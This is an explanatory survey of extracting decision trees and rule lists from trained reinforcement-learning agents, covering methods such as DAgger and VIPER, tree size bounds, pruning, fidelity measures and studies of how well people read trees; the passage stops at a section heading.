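# How large extracted decision trees and rule lists become as tasks gain dimensions and agents gain capability

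## Policies, decision trees and how one is extracted from the other

Policy extraction means copying the behaviour of a trained AI agent into a form that people can read and software can check, usually a decision tree or a list of if-then rules. The agent normally runs on a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell what the agent will do next by reading them. A person can trace a short list of rules by hand, and a program can search it for any situation in which it would lead to a forbidden action.

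Both advantages fade as the copy gets longer. A faithful copy with a hundred thousand rules is hardly more readable than the network it replaces. A copy might have to grow as the agent takes more variables into account or gets better at its task. Most of the evidence on either effect comes from small simulated tasks in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

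### A pole on a cart

The usual first example is a pole hinged to a cart on a frictionless track. *Cart Pole*, the version in the widely used Gymnasium library of test tasks, describes the situation at any moment, called the state, by four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The state dimension is therefore 4. At every step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and collects one point of reward. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the step limit is reached. The return is the total reward collected in one episode. The step limit is 500 in the current version and 200 in the older one, so a perfect return is 500 or 200, depending on which version a paper uses.

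A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. In the cart-pole task, for example, a neural network takes in four numbers describing the state, multiplies and adds them through several layers, and outputs a score for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Capability means how well an agent performs on a fixed task, so a more capable cart-pole agent is one with a higher return. The teacher is the trained agent whose policy someone wants to copy. The copy, which can be a tree, rule list or small program, is the set of extracted rules. Researchers call it the student while an algorithm is still fitting it.

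A decision tree is a branching series of tests that assigns an action to each state. As *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, one starts at the top and follows one branch if the state passes the test and the other if it fails, repeating this until reaching an end point, called a leaf, which names the action. Every point in the tree is a node, and the depth is the number of tests on the longest path to a leaf. Most trees in this literature use axis-aligned tests, which compare one state variable with a threshold, such as whether the pole angle is below 0.05. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, so a single node can express a more complex condition but is harder to read. The rules' vocabulary is the set of features and kinds of test available to them.

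The smallest tree that can choose between actions has three nodes (one test and two leaves). For example, a tree for cart-pole might push right if the pole is rotating to the right and push left otherwise, which drives the cart back under the falling pole. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extracted a tree of this shape from a network that kept the pole up for all 200 steps while moving the cart to the right. The tree also scored 200. An automatic solver then proved in 1.5 seconds that, under a linear approximation of the physics, the tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps.

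A tree with a single test does not always fully match its teacher. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) used seven methods to fit three-node trees to a different perfect cart-pole teacher. Five of the methods gave average returns between 167 and 190 out of 200, and the other two stayed below 20. The fitting method evidently matters as much as the number of nodes allowed.

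### From tree to rule list

Turning a tree into a rule list is mechanical. Each leaf becomes one rule, and the tests on the path to that leaf become its conditions. Take a seven-node tree that first tests which way the pole is rotating and then, on each side, tests the angle (in radians, positive to the right). Its four leaves give four rules:

1. If the pole is rotating left and its angle is below 0.05, push left.
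2. If the pole is rotating left, push right.
3. If the angle is −0.05 or more, push right.
4. Otherwise push left.

Rule 2 can omit "and the angle is 0.05 or more" because rule 1 already covers angles below 0.05. If every test in a tree has two outcomes, a tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests and 2L − 1 nodes, so a 31-node tree has 16 leaves and becomes at most 16 rules.

The shortening works only because the list is ordered. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, defines an ordered list as a finite sequence of rules, each with a set of conditions and an action. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the action, and a last rule with no conditions covers all remaining cases. Without an order, two rules can apply at once and give different actions. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) tested readers on a set of cart-pole rules that included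 "left" for cart velocities between 0.43 and 1.29 and "right" for cart positions between −0.34 and 0.34. One question was which action to take at velocity 0.5 and position 0.3, where both rules apply, so a reader needs to know which takes precedence.

Size is how much there is to read, measured in nodes, leaves, rules or bytes. Fidelity is the share of states in which the extracted rules choose the teacher's action. It depends heavily on where the states come from, since the rules may match the teacher in almost all the states the teacher visits but rarely in other states. Retained return is the return of the extracted rules as a share of the teacher's, so a tree that scores 190 where its teacher scores 200 retains 95%.

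### Copying what the teacher does

The simplest extraction method is behaviour cloning. It records every state the teacher visits over many episodes, together with the action the teacher takes there, and fits a tree to these pairs. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) build their starting trees this way, using a standard software library to fit them to a large set of pairs from the teacher network.

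The fitting step is usually CART, an algorithm from 1984. CART takes all the recorded states, tries many variables and thresholds, and keeps the test that best separates the states by action. A common measure of separation is the Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. Suppose a node holds 100 states, half labelled "left" and half "right". Its impurity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A test that splits the states into two groups of 50, one with 45 lefts and the other with 45 rights, lowers the impurity of each group to 0.18. CART then repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a size limit or has nothing left to separate. It picks the best test at each node without looking ahead, so the tree may be larger than necessary.

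A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that the student has few examples of the states its own mistakes lead to. A good teacher keeps the pole near vertical, so the record contains very few badly tilted poles. After one wrong push, the student may face a pole tilted at eight degrees, a state for which it has no examples. Its next action is close to a guess and may lead to a state even less like those in the record.

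Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, build on earlier work by two of them to show how much a student's mistakes can add to the cost of an episode. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, an episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance that the student makes a mistake during an episode is at most about Tε. After a mistake, it may incur the full cost on each remaining step, up to T of them. The expected extra cost can therefore reach T²ε, and in some tasks it does grow with the square of T. Over 200 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand allows an extra cost of 40. An error rate of one in a hundred allows 400, which is more than the episode's maximum possible cost of 200, so the bound is no longer informative.

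More recordings of the same kind do not help much. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to copy a person steering a kart around a floating track in a racing game. Falls per lap did not decrease as the data grew, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario, which often ended up pressed against one, had no example of how to get away.

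### DAgger: record where the student goes

The remedy of Ross and colleagues is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It changes whose states go into the record:

1. Let the teacher play, and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a student to the record.
3. Let the student play. Add every state it reaches to the record, together with the action the teacher would have taken there.
4. Fit a new student to the whole record and return to step 3.

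After a set number of rounds, DAgger keeps the student that does best in validation. The student's mistakes supply the examples that were missing from the training data. If it lets the pole tilt to eight degrees, that state is added to the data with the correct push. DAgger needs a teacher that can label any state on request. This is laborious for a human driver but takes almost no computation for a neural network, so DAgger is well suited to extraction.

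After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a controller for the kart game that never fell off the track. In the Mario game, it beat every alternative that Ross and colleagues tried. It did slightly better there when the teacher took over some of the actions in early rounds, with an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. The teacher's actions may have freed Mario from the spots where early students got stuck.

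The guarantee also improves. The student's shortfall relative to the teacher now grows as uTε, where ε measures how often the two disagree on states the student itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the shortfall if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. But if a mistake can end the episode, u may be as large as T, and the shortfall can grow with T² again.

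Garrido-Merchán compares cloning and DAgger for extracting rule lists on LunarLander, in which an agent with an eight-variable state has to set a spacecraft down softly. Rule lists cloned from the states the teacher visited crashed at every level of detail, with returns between −467 and −240, even though their agreement with the teacher on held-out states rose as the rules became finer. DAgger partly fixed this, with returns rising from −201 for the coarsest rules to 155 for the finest, compared with the teacher's 221. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm and small errors tend to correct themselves, cloning and DAgger performed about equally well. The damage from compounding errors therefore depends a good deal on how well the task tolerates mistakes.

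### VIPER: weight each state by what a mistake would cost

Basic DAgger treats every disagreement between the tree and the policy it imitates as equally important. Bastani and colleagues found that this made the trees much larger than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, keeps the DAgger loop but weights each state by how much a wrong action there could reduce future reward.

The price comes from two quantities that many reinforcement-learning agents estimate anyway. The value V(s) is the return the teacher can still expect from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and the teacher handles everything after that. VIPER gives each state the weight

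w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the teacher's value minus the value of the worst action. Suppose 150 steps of a cart-pole episode remain. If the pole stands upright and still, a wrong push does no lasting harm, since the teacher corrects it at the next step. Both actions are worth about 150 and the weight is close to 0. If the pole is leaning right and at the last point from which the teacher can save it, a push to the left might leave only two more points to collect, and the weight is 148.

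In each round of VIPER, the current student plays a batch of episodes (the teacher plays in the first round), and the algorithm adds the visited states, with the teacher's actions, to the record. It then draws a fresh training set from the record, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight, and trains a tree on that set with CART. After the last round, it keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each. CART needs no modification. It still counts misclassified examples, but critical states now appear many times in the training set and harmless ones rarely or never.

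Weighting the training states makes the tree smaller by reducing the number of tests, each of which adds at least one node. An unweighted fit uses tests to reproduce the teacher network's choice even in states where left and right are equally good, and in those states the choice may follow an irregular boundary unrelated to reward. Weighting removes most of these states from the training set, so CART places its tests where a wrong action would greatly reduce reward. At a perfect score in Pong, VIPER's tree had 769 nodes and DAgger's had 7,967. Bastani and colleagues say this difference is likely due to VIPER's accuracy on the critical states.

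Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound in which the student's lost reward grows as Tε, without the factor u. Here ε measures the reward at stake in disagreements rather than their number, so the bound is good only when the student gets the critical states right. The proof covers a version of the algorithm with students that are simpler to optimise than trees, and they call their procedure for trees a heuristic.

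Many modern teachers produce action probabilities but no Q values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight given to a state also depends on its worst action, even if the student would choose a different wrong one. This makes no difference with two actions, but with eighteen it can make a state look critical because of a mistake no student would make. An ordinary leaf outputs one fixed action, while a robot joint accepts any torque in a range, so using a tree introduces quantization error. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a 2026 paper that still uses VIPER as its reference point, defines this error as the difference between the teacher's action and the leaf's.

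### More agreement, less reward

A small example in the VIPER paper shows that agreement and return can diverge completely. An agent starts at position 0 in a row of 21 positions, numbered −10 to 10, and an episode has 33 steps. (Bastani and colleagues state the example for a row of any length.) Reaching position 10 gives a reward of 32.5 and ends the episode. Position −9 has a trapdoor, and going down through it gives a reward of 33. An agent that walks past the trapdoor to −10 can only leave the row, and gets nothing.

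The teacher walks left to −9 and then goes down. Suppose the vocabulary is so limited that the student can follow only one of two policies, "always left" or "always right".

| Policy | Agrees with the teacher, on states it visits | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 11 actions, the reference | 33 |
| Always left | 10 of 11 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 11 | 32.5 |

The policy "always left" matches the teacher at every position except the trapdoor, the only one that mattered. "Always right" differs from the teacher at ten of the eleven positions and loses half a point. An algorithm that maximises agreement with the teacher therefore picks "always left", even though that policy earns nothing.

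We can now measure each disagreement by the value it loses. At positions 0 to 8, a step to the right loses nothing, since the teacher could still turn round and reach the trapdoor in time. The step from 9 to 10 loses 0.5, so "always right" loses 0.5 in total, exactly the gap between its return and the teacher's. For "always left", the single disagreement at −9 loses 33, which is again exactly the gap. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the values lost at each step along the student's own path always equals its shortfall in return.

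The example supports weighting each mistake by the loss from the action the student actually takes. VIPER's weight is cruder because it uses the loss from the worst action. In the paper's setup, attempting an unavailable move, such as going down anywhere but at −9, also ends the episode with no reward. The worst action therefore loses 33 almost everywhere along the row, and the weight no longer singles out the trapdoor. If only available moves count, the weights become 0 at most positions, 0.5 at position 9 and 33 at the trapdoor, and the weighting favors the right policy. Li and colleagues build on the distinction between the action taken and the worst action with an algorithm that scores every action at each split, whereas VIPER only separates right actions from wrong ones.

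Milder versions occur in practice. One of Garrido-Merchán's rule lists for cart-pole had nine rules that resembled textbook instructions for balancing the pole. It agreed with the teacher on about 90% of held-out states but scored about 210, compared with the teacher's 490.

### How the variants compare now

VIPER dates from 2018, and researchers still use it, both as a tool and as a baseline. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison. Kohler and colleagues wrote this family of methods as one algorithm with two settings, the number of rounds and whether VIPER's weighting is used. With one round the algorithm is behaviour cloning, with several rounds it is DAgger, and with several rounds and the weighting it is Q-DAgger, the general method of which VIPER is the tree version.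 They then produced some 40,000 copies of existing agents.

DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning on simple control tasks such as cart-pole and on MuJoCo, a simulator of walking and swimming robots. The weighted variant did best on four Atari games, where the input was object positions instead of pixels. Copies almost always matched their teachers on the simple control tasks, but even the best copying method fell short of the teachers on average on the robots and the Atari games.

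The comparison supports only limited conclusions. Kohler and colleagues averaged over four kinds of student (linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small neural networks), so the ranking is not specific to trees. They did not run behaviour cloning on Atari, or the weighted variant on the robot tasks, whose teachers were incompatible with it. The Atari result comes from five repetitions per method, compared with fifty for the simple tasks.

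Other experiments test the student's states and the weights separately. Li and colleagues ran VIPER on Pong with its weights but without the student's states, and the score dropped from a perfect 21 to −7.6. Their own algorithm did about as well as full VIPER using only the teacher's states, so a better-informed fit can apparently make up for the missing data. Garrido-Merchán fitted trees with DAgger's data, with and without a VIPER-style weight. In cart-pole, the unweighted trees beat the rule lists by 78.5 points and the weighted trees beat them by 76.2; in Acrobot, the margins were 15.0 and 14.0. The weight did not visibly improve the return, though the teachers had no Q values and the weight was a substitute computed from the network's action scores. The case for collecting the student's states is stronger than the case for weighting. The case for weighting rests mainly on harder games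 and on tree size, which few of these comparisons measure.

### The question of size

All of these methods take a size limit as an input, and how much of the teacher's return a tree keeps under a given limit varies widely from task to task. Ringer and Tokic allowed each of their trees up to 1,024 leaves. The tree for cart-pole, which has four state variables, kept 98% of the teacher's return. The trees for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated runners with 17 state variables each, kept 56% and 46%. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the leaf limit caused these losses. But the runners differ from cart-pole in more than dimension, since they need a continuous torque at several joints, while the cart only needs to be pushed left or right. Continuous actions alone can't explain the losses either, because the tree for a simulated swimmer with eight state variables kept all of its teacher's return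 under the same limit.

The sizes from such experiments are also an unreliable guide to the size a task requires. The cart-pole tree grew far larger than balancing a pole needs because the limit allowed it, and pruning later cut it to a handful of leaves. The quantity of interest is the size of the smallest set of rules that reaches a stated fidelity or retained return. How does that size change as the state gains variables, or as the teacher gets better at the same task?

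## Size: what is counted, what is needed and what people can follow

The size of a decision tree depends on what one counts. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests and 2,047 nodes, but its depth is only 10, so someone working out a single action makes ten comparisons. A lopsided tree with as many leaves can have a depth of 1,023. Writing the balanced tree as unordered rules, each carrying every test on its path, produces 1,024 rules of ten conditions, or 10,240 conditions in total. This is about ten times the number of tests in the tree, because the rules repeat the tests they share, and the top test appears in all 1,024.

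A count of rules therefore means little without their length. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1995 definition of comprehensibility that combines the number of rules with the number of conditions per rule. In their experiments they count parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, which puts trees and networks on one scale. Their main task was mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The teacher network had 1,419 parameters. Ordinary trees of depth 7, 8 and 9 had 330, 446 and 570, and matched or slightly outperformed it. A "soft" tree of depth 5 had only 190, but it is harder to trace by hand than the ordinary trees because each of its tests weighs position and velocity together and gives a probability of branching right.

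### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will do. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton pointed out in 2018 that this covers two tasks, reproducing the calculation for a single state and reading through the entire model. Kohler and colleagues measured both without human subjects. They used the time a processor takes to compute one action as a proxy for following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for reading the whole policy.

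Raw timings would mostly reflect the software, since a network can use fast array operations that a tree cannot. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy before timing it, rewriting it as plain Python that performs each multiplication and comparison separately and in sequence. A linear policy for mountain car, for example, becomes three weighted sums of position and velocity, one for each action, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Before unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same scores however many parameters they had.

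On the simple control tasks, trees and small networks ranked differently on time and on bytes. Trees were faster, because a tree runs only the tests on one path while a network does all its arithmetic for every action. A balanced tree with 64 leaves, for example, runs only six of its 63 tests per action. All 63 count towards its size in bytes, however, and small networks could take fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. When Kohler and colleagues compared return with either measure, a network gave the best trade-off on LunarLander and a tree gave the best on Pong.

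These measurements come from computers, and a processor multiplies a velocity by −30.830 about as easily as it checks whether the velocity is below 0.05. Most people find the multiplication harder, so the time measure probably understates how much easier a tree is for people to follow.

### Why extracted trees grow larger than they need to

However size is counted, the tree an algorithm produces gives only an upper limit on the size the task requires. Some of its tests may be redundant. Suppose a node holds 100 states, 70 of them labelled "left". A test that separates them into one group of 50 with 44 lefts and another of 50 with 26 lefts lowers the average impurity, so CART may well choose it. If growth stops there, both leaves name the same action and the test has no effect on behaviour. When a test's two leaves name the same action, Ringer and Tokic's routine replaces the test and its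 leaves with a single leaf. Trees do not always grow to the maximum allowed size. Their mountain-car tree stopped at 340 leaves even when they allowed 2,048.

Greedy construction can also make a tree far larger than it needs to be. Suppose the state consists of 20 switches, and the correct action is "right" when exactly one of switches A and B is on, and "left" otherwise. The other 18 switches are irrelevant. A tree that tests A and then B on each side needs only four leaves. But if every combination of switches is equally common, testing A alone leaves the impurity at 0.5, because half of the states on each side still call for "right". Testing any irrelevant switch also leaves it at 0.5, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing A first and may work through the irrelevant switches before it. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, use this two-variable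 example to show how badly such a method can fail. With n variables, an algorithm that picks the variable most correlated with the answer may build a tree of size on the order of 2ⁿ, or around a million for 20 switches, before it beats guessing.

A better criterion avoids this trap. The influence of a variable is the share of states in which changing that variable alone changes the correct answer. In the example, A and B have influence 1 and the other switches 0, so an algorithm that tests the most influential variable first finds the four-leaf tree. Blanc and colleagues analysed a method of this kind, which repeatedly splits the leaf with the highest product of two numbers: the probability of reaching it and the influence of its best variable. If the smallest exact tree has size s, and the greedy tree may be wrong in a share ε of states, the greedy tree's size is at most

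s^O(log(s/ε) · log(1/ε)).

They also prove that, for any ε below one half, there are functions on which the greedy tree grows to at least

s^Ω̃(log s).

The symbols O and Ω̃ omit constants, and Ω̃ also omits smaller logarithmic factors. The exponent rises with s, so no fixed power of the smallest size, such as its square or cube, limits the size of the greedy tree. If one ignores the omitted factors and takes logarithms to base 2, a function that needs 16 leaves could lead to a greedy tree with 16⁴, or 65,536, leaves. When no error is allowed, the greedy tree can be exponentially larger than the smallest one.

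These bounds do not apply directly to CART, because it chooses tests by impurity. Blanc and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound for CART and other impurity-based methods, with an exponent that grows like the fourth root of log s. This bound holds even for monotone functions, where turning a variable on can change the answer in only one direction, so the problem extends beyond puzzles like the two switches.

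These are worst-case results for yes/no variables and uniformly random states. They show that bad functions exist, but not how often control tasks resemble them. But Blanc and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the influence method finds the smallest possible tree whenever the correct answer depends on whether a weighted sum of the variables passes a threshold.

### Searching for the best small tree

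One can avoid greedy construction by fixing the size of the tree and searching for the best tree of that size. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, do this without imitating a teacher. They write the task as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the variable and threshold of each test, the action at each leaf, and how often the agent takes each action in each state. The constraints make these frequencies consistent with the task's dynamics and with the action the tree selects in each state. A solver then maximises the expected reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. It tracks the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the reward that any tree of that size could achieve. When the best tree's reward equals the bound, the solver has proved that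 no tree of that size is better.

Vos and Verwer allowed trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves, and gave the solver two hours on each of 13 small tasks. The trees came close to the best possible policy of any size on eight tasks, and the solver completed its proof on seven. The comparison with VIPER, which also built depth-3 trees and had an optimal teacher, shows how much return a poor choice of tests can lose. In these figures, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 that of the best policy without a size limit:

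| Task | Number of states | VIPER | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

XOR is a version of the two-switch problem, and eight leaves solve it completely if the search looks ahead. The frozen lake is a slippery grid with holes, where imitation caused the problem. The teacher often crossed the right-hand side of the large grid, so VIPER used leaves to copy its moves there. VIPER's own agent never reached that side and fell into holes on the left, where it had too few leaves to steer.

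A tree that copies a policy exactly can be far larger than one that only has to perform well. In a task of guiding a robot through a 5 × 5 × 5 block of cells, a tool that reproduces the optimal policy in every state needed 68 tests. A tree found by search earned the same return with seven tests.

The method needs a complete description of the task, including the probability of every transition, and its running time can grow exponentially. The smallest frozen lake task took two seconds, while a stock-ordering task with 101 states and 100 actions took about 42 minutes. The solver ran out of time on six tasks. On tic-tac-toe, its tree performed worse than VIPER's tree of the same depth, so it was still far from finding the best tree.

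Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, break the problem into rounds. In each round, they fix the estimated value of every state, search for the tree that improves most on those values, then recompute the values under the new tree. Fixing the values makes the states independent of one another, so the search has to branch only on the tree's structure and can run in parallel. They tested the method on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states, again with depth-3 trees and an hour for each task.

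SPOT's gains over Vos and Verwer's method were mostly small where that method already worked, such as a rise from 0.774 to 0.809 on a task about restarting crashed computers. The largest percentage gains started from scores near zero, such as a 506% gain on one network protocol, from 0.0005 to 0.003. The exception was a protocol called Firewire, where the return rose from 0.05 to 0.64, but only when the search began from a tree that the older method had found in five minutes. When SPOT started from scratch, it scored slightly below zero on Firewire. SPOT is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if some tree of the permitted size can express an optimal policy, which is often uncertain.

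The two papers report scores on different scales. For tic-tac-toe, Xiong and colleagues score the older method at −1.01, and Vos and Verwer score it at 0.43.

Neither method directly finds the smallest tree, so finding it would require raising the permitted size step by step until the return reaches the target. The depth-3 results show that eight leaves are enough for near-optimal play in several tasks with a few hundred states, but not whether fewer would be enough. Cart-pole and the simulated robots have continuous states, which both methods would need to divide into a finite grid before listing them.

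### Cutting a large tree down

Pruning starts from the other end and needs only a simulator. Ringer and Tokic's method rests on the idea that rarely used parts of a tree matter least:

1. Run the tree on the task and count how often each node comes into use.
2. Remove a batch of the least-used nodes, and merge any leaves that now agree.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. Keep the cut if the return is high enough. Otherwise split the batch in half and try each half, until only the nodes that cause the loss remain.

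The check on return is essential because some rarely used nodes save the agent from disaster. One setting limits the loss at each step, and another sets the lowest acceptable return overall. Suppose the original cart-pole tree scores 500, a single step may lose 2% of that, and the return may not fall below 90% of it. If the current tree scores 480, the next must score at least 470. If it scores 455, the next must score at least 450. A lucky run cannot raise the requirement above 490. The procedure ends when any further removal would break these limits. On most tasks it did better than cutting the tree at a fixed depth or merging nodes with low impurity.

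In its last steps on cart-pole, the method cut the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. A six-leaf tree has five tests and 11 nodes, and fits easily on a page. A smaller tree may be possible, since pruning deletes tests but never replaces them with better ones. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with a single test that got a perfect score on the shorter, 200-step version of the task.

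The result for LunarLanderContinuous, a version of the landing task with continuous engine thrust, is harder to read. These are some of the steps Ringer and Tokic report:

| Leaves | Return | Retained return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
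| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

Cutting the tree by 97%, from 1,024 leaves to 32, lowered retained return by only about 11 percentage points. But the tree with 32 leaves did much better than the one with 116, and removing one more leaf lowered return by 38 points. With a spread of 91 to 164 around the averages, differences this large may be partly chance, and the best row in a noisy series tends to be a lucky one. The table is better evidence that a few dozen leaves keep roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the teacher's return than it is for any exact minimum.

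### One network, two rules or six thousand

The choice of extraction method can change the rule count more than anything about the model being copied. The clearest figures come from ordinary classification, where a network assigns a label to each case and nothing unfolds over time. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, trained networks on 70% of each of eight public datasets. They then used six methods to extract rules from the networks' answers on the remaining 30%, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. One dataset describes 6,497 wines by 12 features and sorts them into seven classes. The average results for five of the methods were:

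| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxREN | 2 | 3.0 | 47% |
| CORTEX | 22 | 4.9 | 86% |
| CART tree | 144 | 8.7 | 100% |
| C4.5-PANE | 805 | 10.6 | 94% |
| REFNE | 6,308 | 2.0 | 55% |

The rule counts differ by a factor of about 3,000. REFNE allows at most three conditions per rule, so it produces thousands of short rules, which together cover only 71% of the wines. Counting conditions instead of rules narrows the gap between the two longest lists, with roughly 12,700 conditions for REFNE and roughly 8,500 for C4.5-PANE. More rules do not reliably bring more fidelity. On a dataset of credit applicants, CORTEX reached 87.5% fidelity with 12 rules and C4.5-PANE reached 86.2% with 205.

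The fidelity scores make the methods look better than they are. The plain CART tree scores 100% on all eight datasets, which suggests that Kopanja and colleagues measured agreement on the same cases they had used to fit the rules. A tree can score 100% on those cases by memorising them.

The sixth method, TREPAN, appears in their results with about 1,500 rules on every dataset, which is probably an error. The average rises by two to six rules from each dataset to the next, and the standard deviation is 885 throughout. A running total that climbed steadily to about 3,000 because it was never reset between runs would produce this pattern. The true counts may be a handful of rules per dataset, which would place TREPAN among the methods with the fewest rules instead of near the top.

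Comparing rule counts between two tasks, or between a weak teacher and a strong one, is informative about the teachers only if the extraction method and the required fidelity stay the same.

### What people can follow

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested how the structure of a tree affects the people who use it. Their 69 participants were mostly students and researchers in computing in Slovenia and Croatia, and 52 of them finished the whole survey of 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, so nobody needed special knowledge. Four kinds of task had right and wrong answers:

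| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Identify which features would have to change to put it in another class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of some members of a class, such as birds that do not fly | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

The strongest influence was the depth of the leaf that held the answer. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16 of 18, but had no effect on accuracy. More leaves also made people slower, though hardly at all when the answer was near the top. The number of leaves mattered more, relative to depth, in tasks that required people to look over more of the tree. This fits the distinction Kohler and colleagues draw between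 the effort of following one decision, which depends on depth, and the effort of surveying the whole tree, which depends on the number of leaves.

When participants rated entire trees, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.74 with the sum of the depths of all leaves, and 0.57 with depth. The sum of leaf depths equals the number of conditions in the tree when it is written out as unordered rules. The ratings cover only 11 small trees.

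Presentation mattered about as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten by an average of 1.92. They preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Extracted policies often come as program text with variables called s[0] and s[1], so they may be hard to read even when they have few leaves.

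Other studies give similar evidence but do not add a scale. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, asked business students with no previous experience to classify a case, check a statement and decide whether two models were equivalent, and recorded their accuracy, time and confidence. Piltaver and colleagues report that the students did better with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case than with trees or rules, and count the study among those that found larger models harder to understand. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, people learned to use trees to decide which patients needed further tests for cancer, and their understanding varied with the characteristics of the tree. A model trained on those results could select trees that people understood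 better, and it also helped in a second experiment on Crohn's disease.

None of this evidence supports a specific limit on tree size. Participants in Piltaver and colleagues' study rated even the hardest tree as easier than "difficult" on average, and their classification accuracy had not begun to fall at 11 leaves. Limits such as depth 3 are conventions. Vos and Verwer use that limit and consider 68 tests very complex for a person, but they acknowledge that the right limit is debatable.

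The six-leaf cart-pole tree is within the range people handled in these tests. The survey's largest trees had 11 leaves, so the 29-leaf lander tree is almost three times as large and a 1,024-leaf tree is more than 90 times as large. The gap is smaller for tracing a single action, because a balanced 1,024-leaf tree requires ten comparisons and participants followed paths up to seven deep. Looking for a rare but dangerous branch is more like the search for the flightless bird, where students got 36% of the questions wrong and data-mining experts got 11% wrong.

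## Fidelity: agreeing with the agent, performing like it and sharing its safety properties

An extracted tree's faithfulness to its teacher can be judged by three standards, which are action agreement (fidelity in the narrow sense), retained return and property transfer. Property transfer means that a statement checked on the tree, such as "the drones collide in at most 1% of episodes", also holds for the teacher.

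The right standard depends on whether the tree or the network is deployed. If the tree replaces the network, the tree's own return and verified properties matter, and disagreement with the network is harmless unless it lowers that return or violates one of those properties. If the network stays in use and the tree only describes it, the tree should be judged by how well it predicts the network's actions, not by its return. A proof about the tree is then useful only if it also holds for the network.

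A perfect return does not guarantee a safety property. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a neural network that played a toy version of Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a bouncing ball. The tree and the network both averaged a perfect 250 over 50 test games. A solver then searched for starting positions from which the tree could lose, and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The network did not lose from that position, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had other faults. In one of their cart-pole experiments, the tree and the network both earned a perfect return, but neither was stable, meaning that neither made the pole settle towards the upright position.

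### Agreement on which states?

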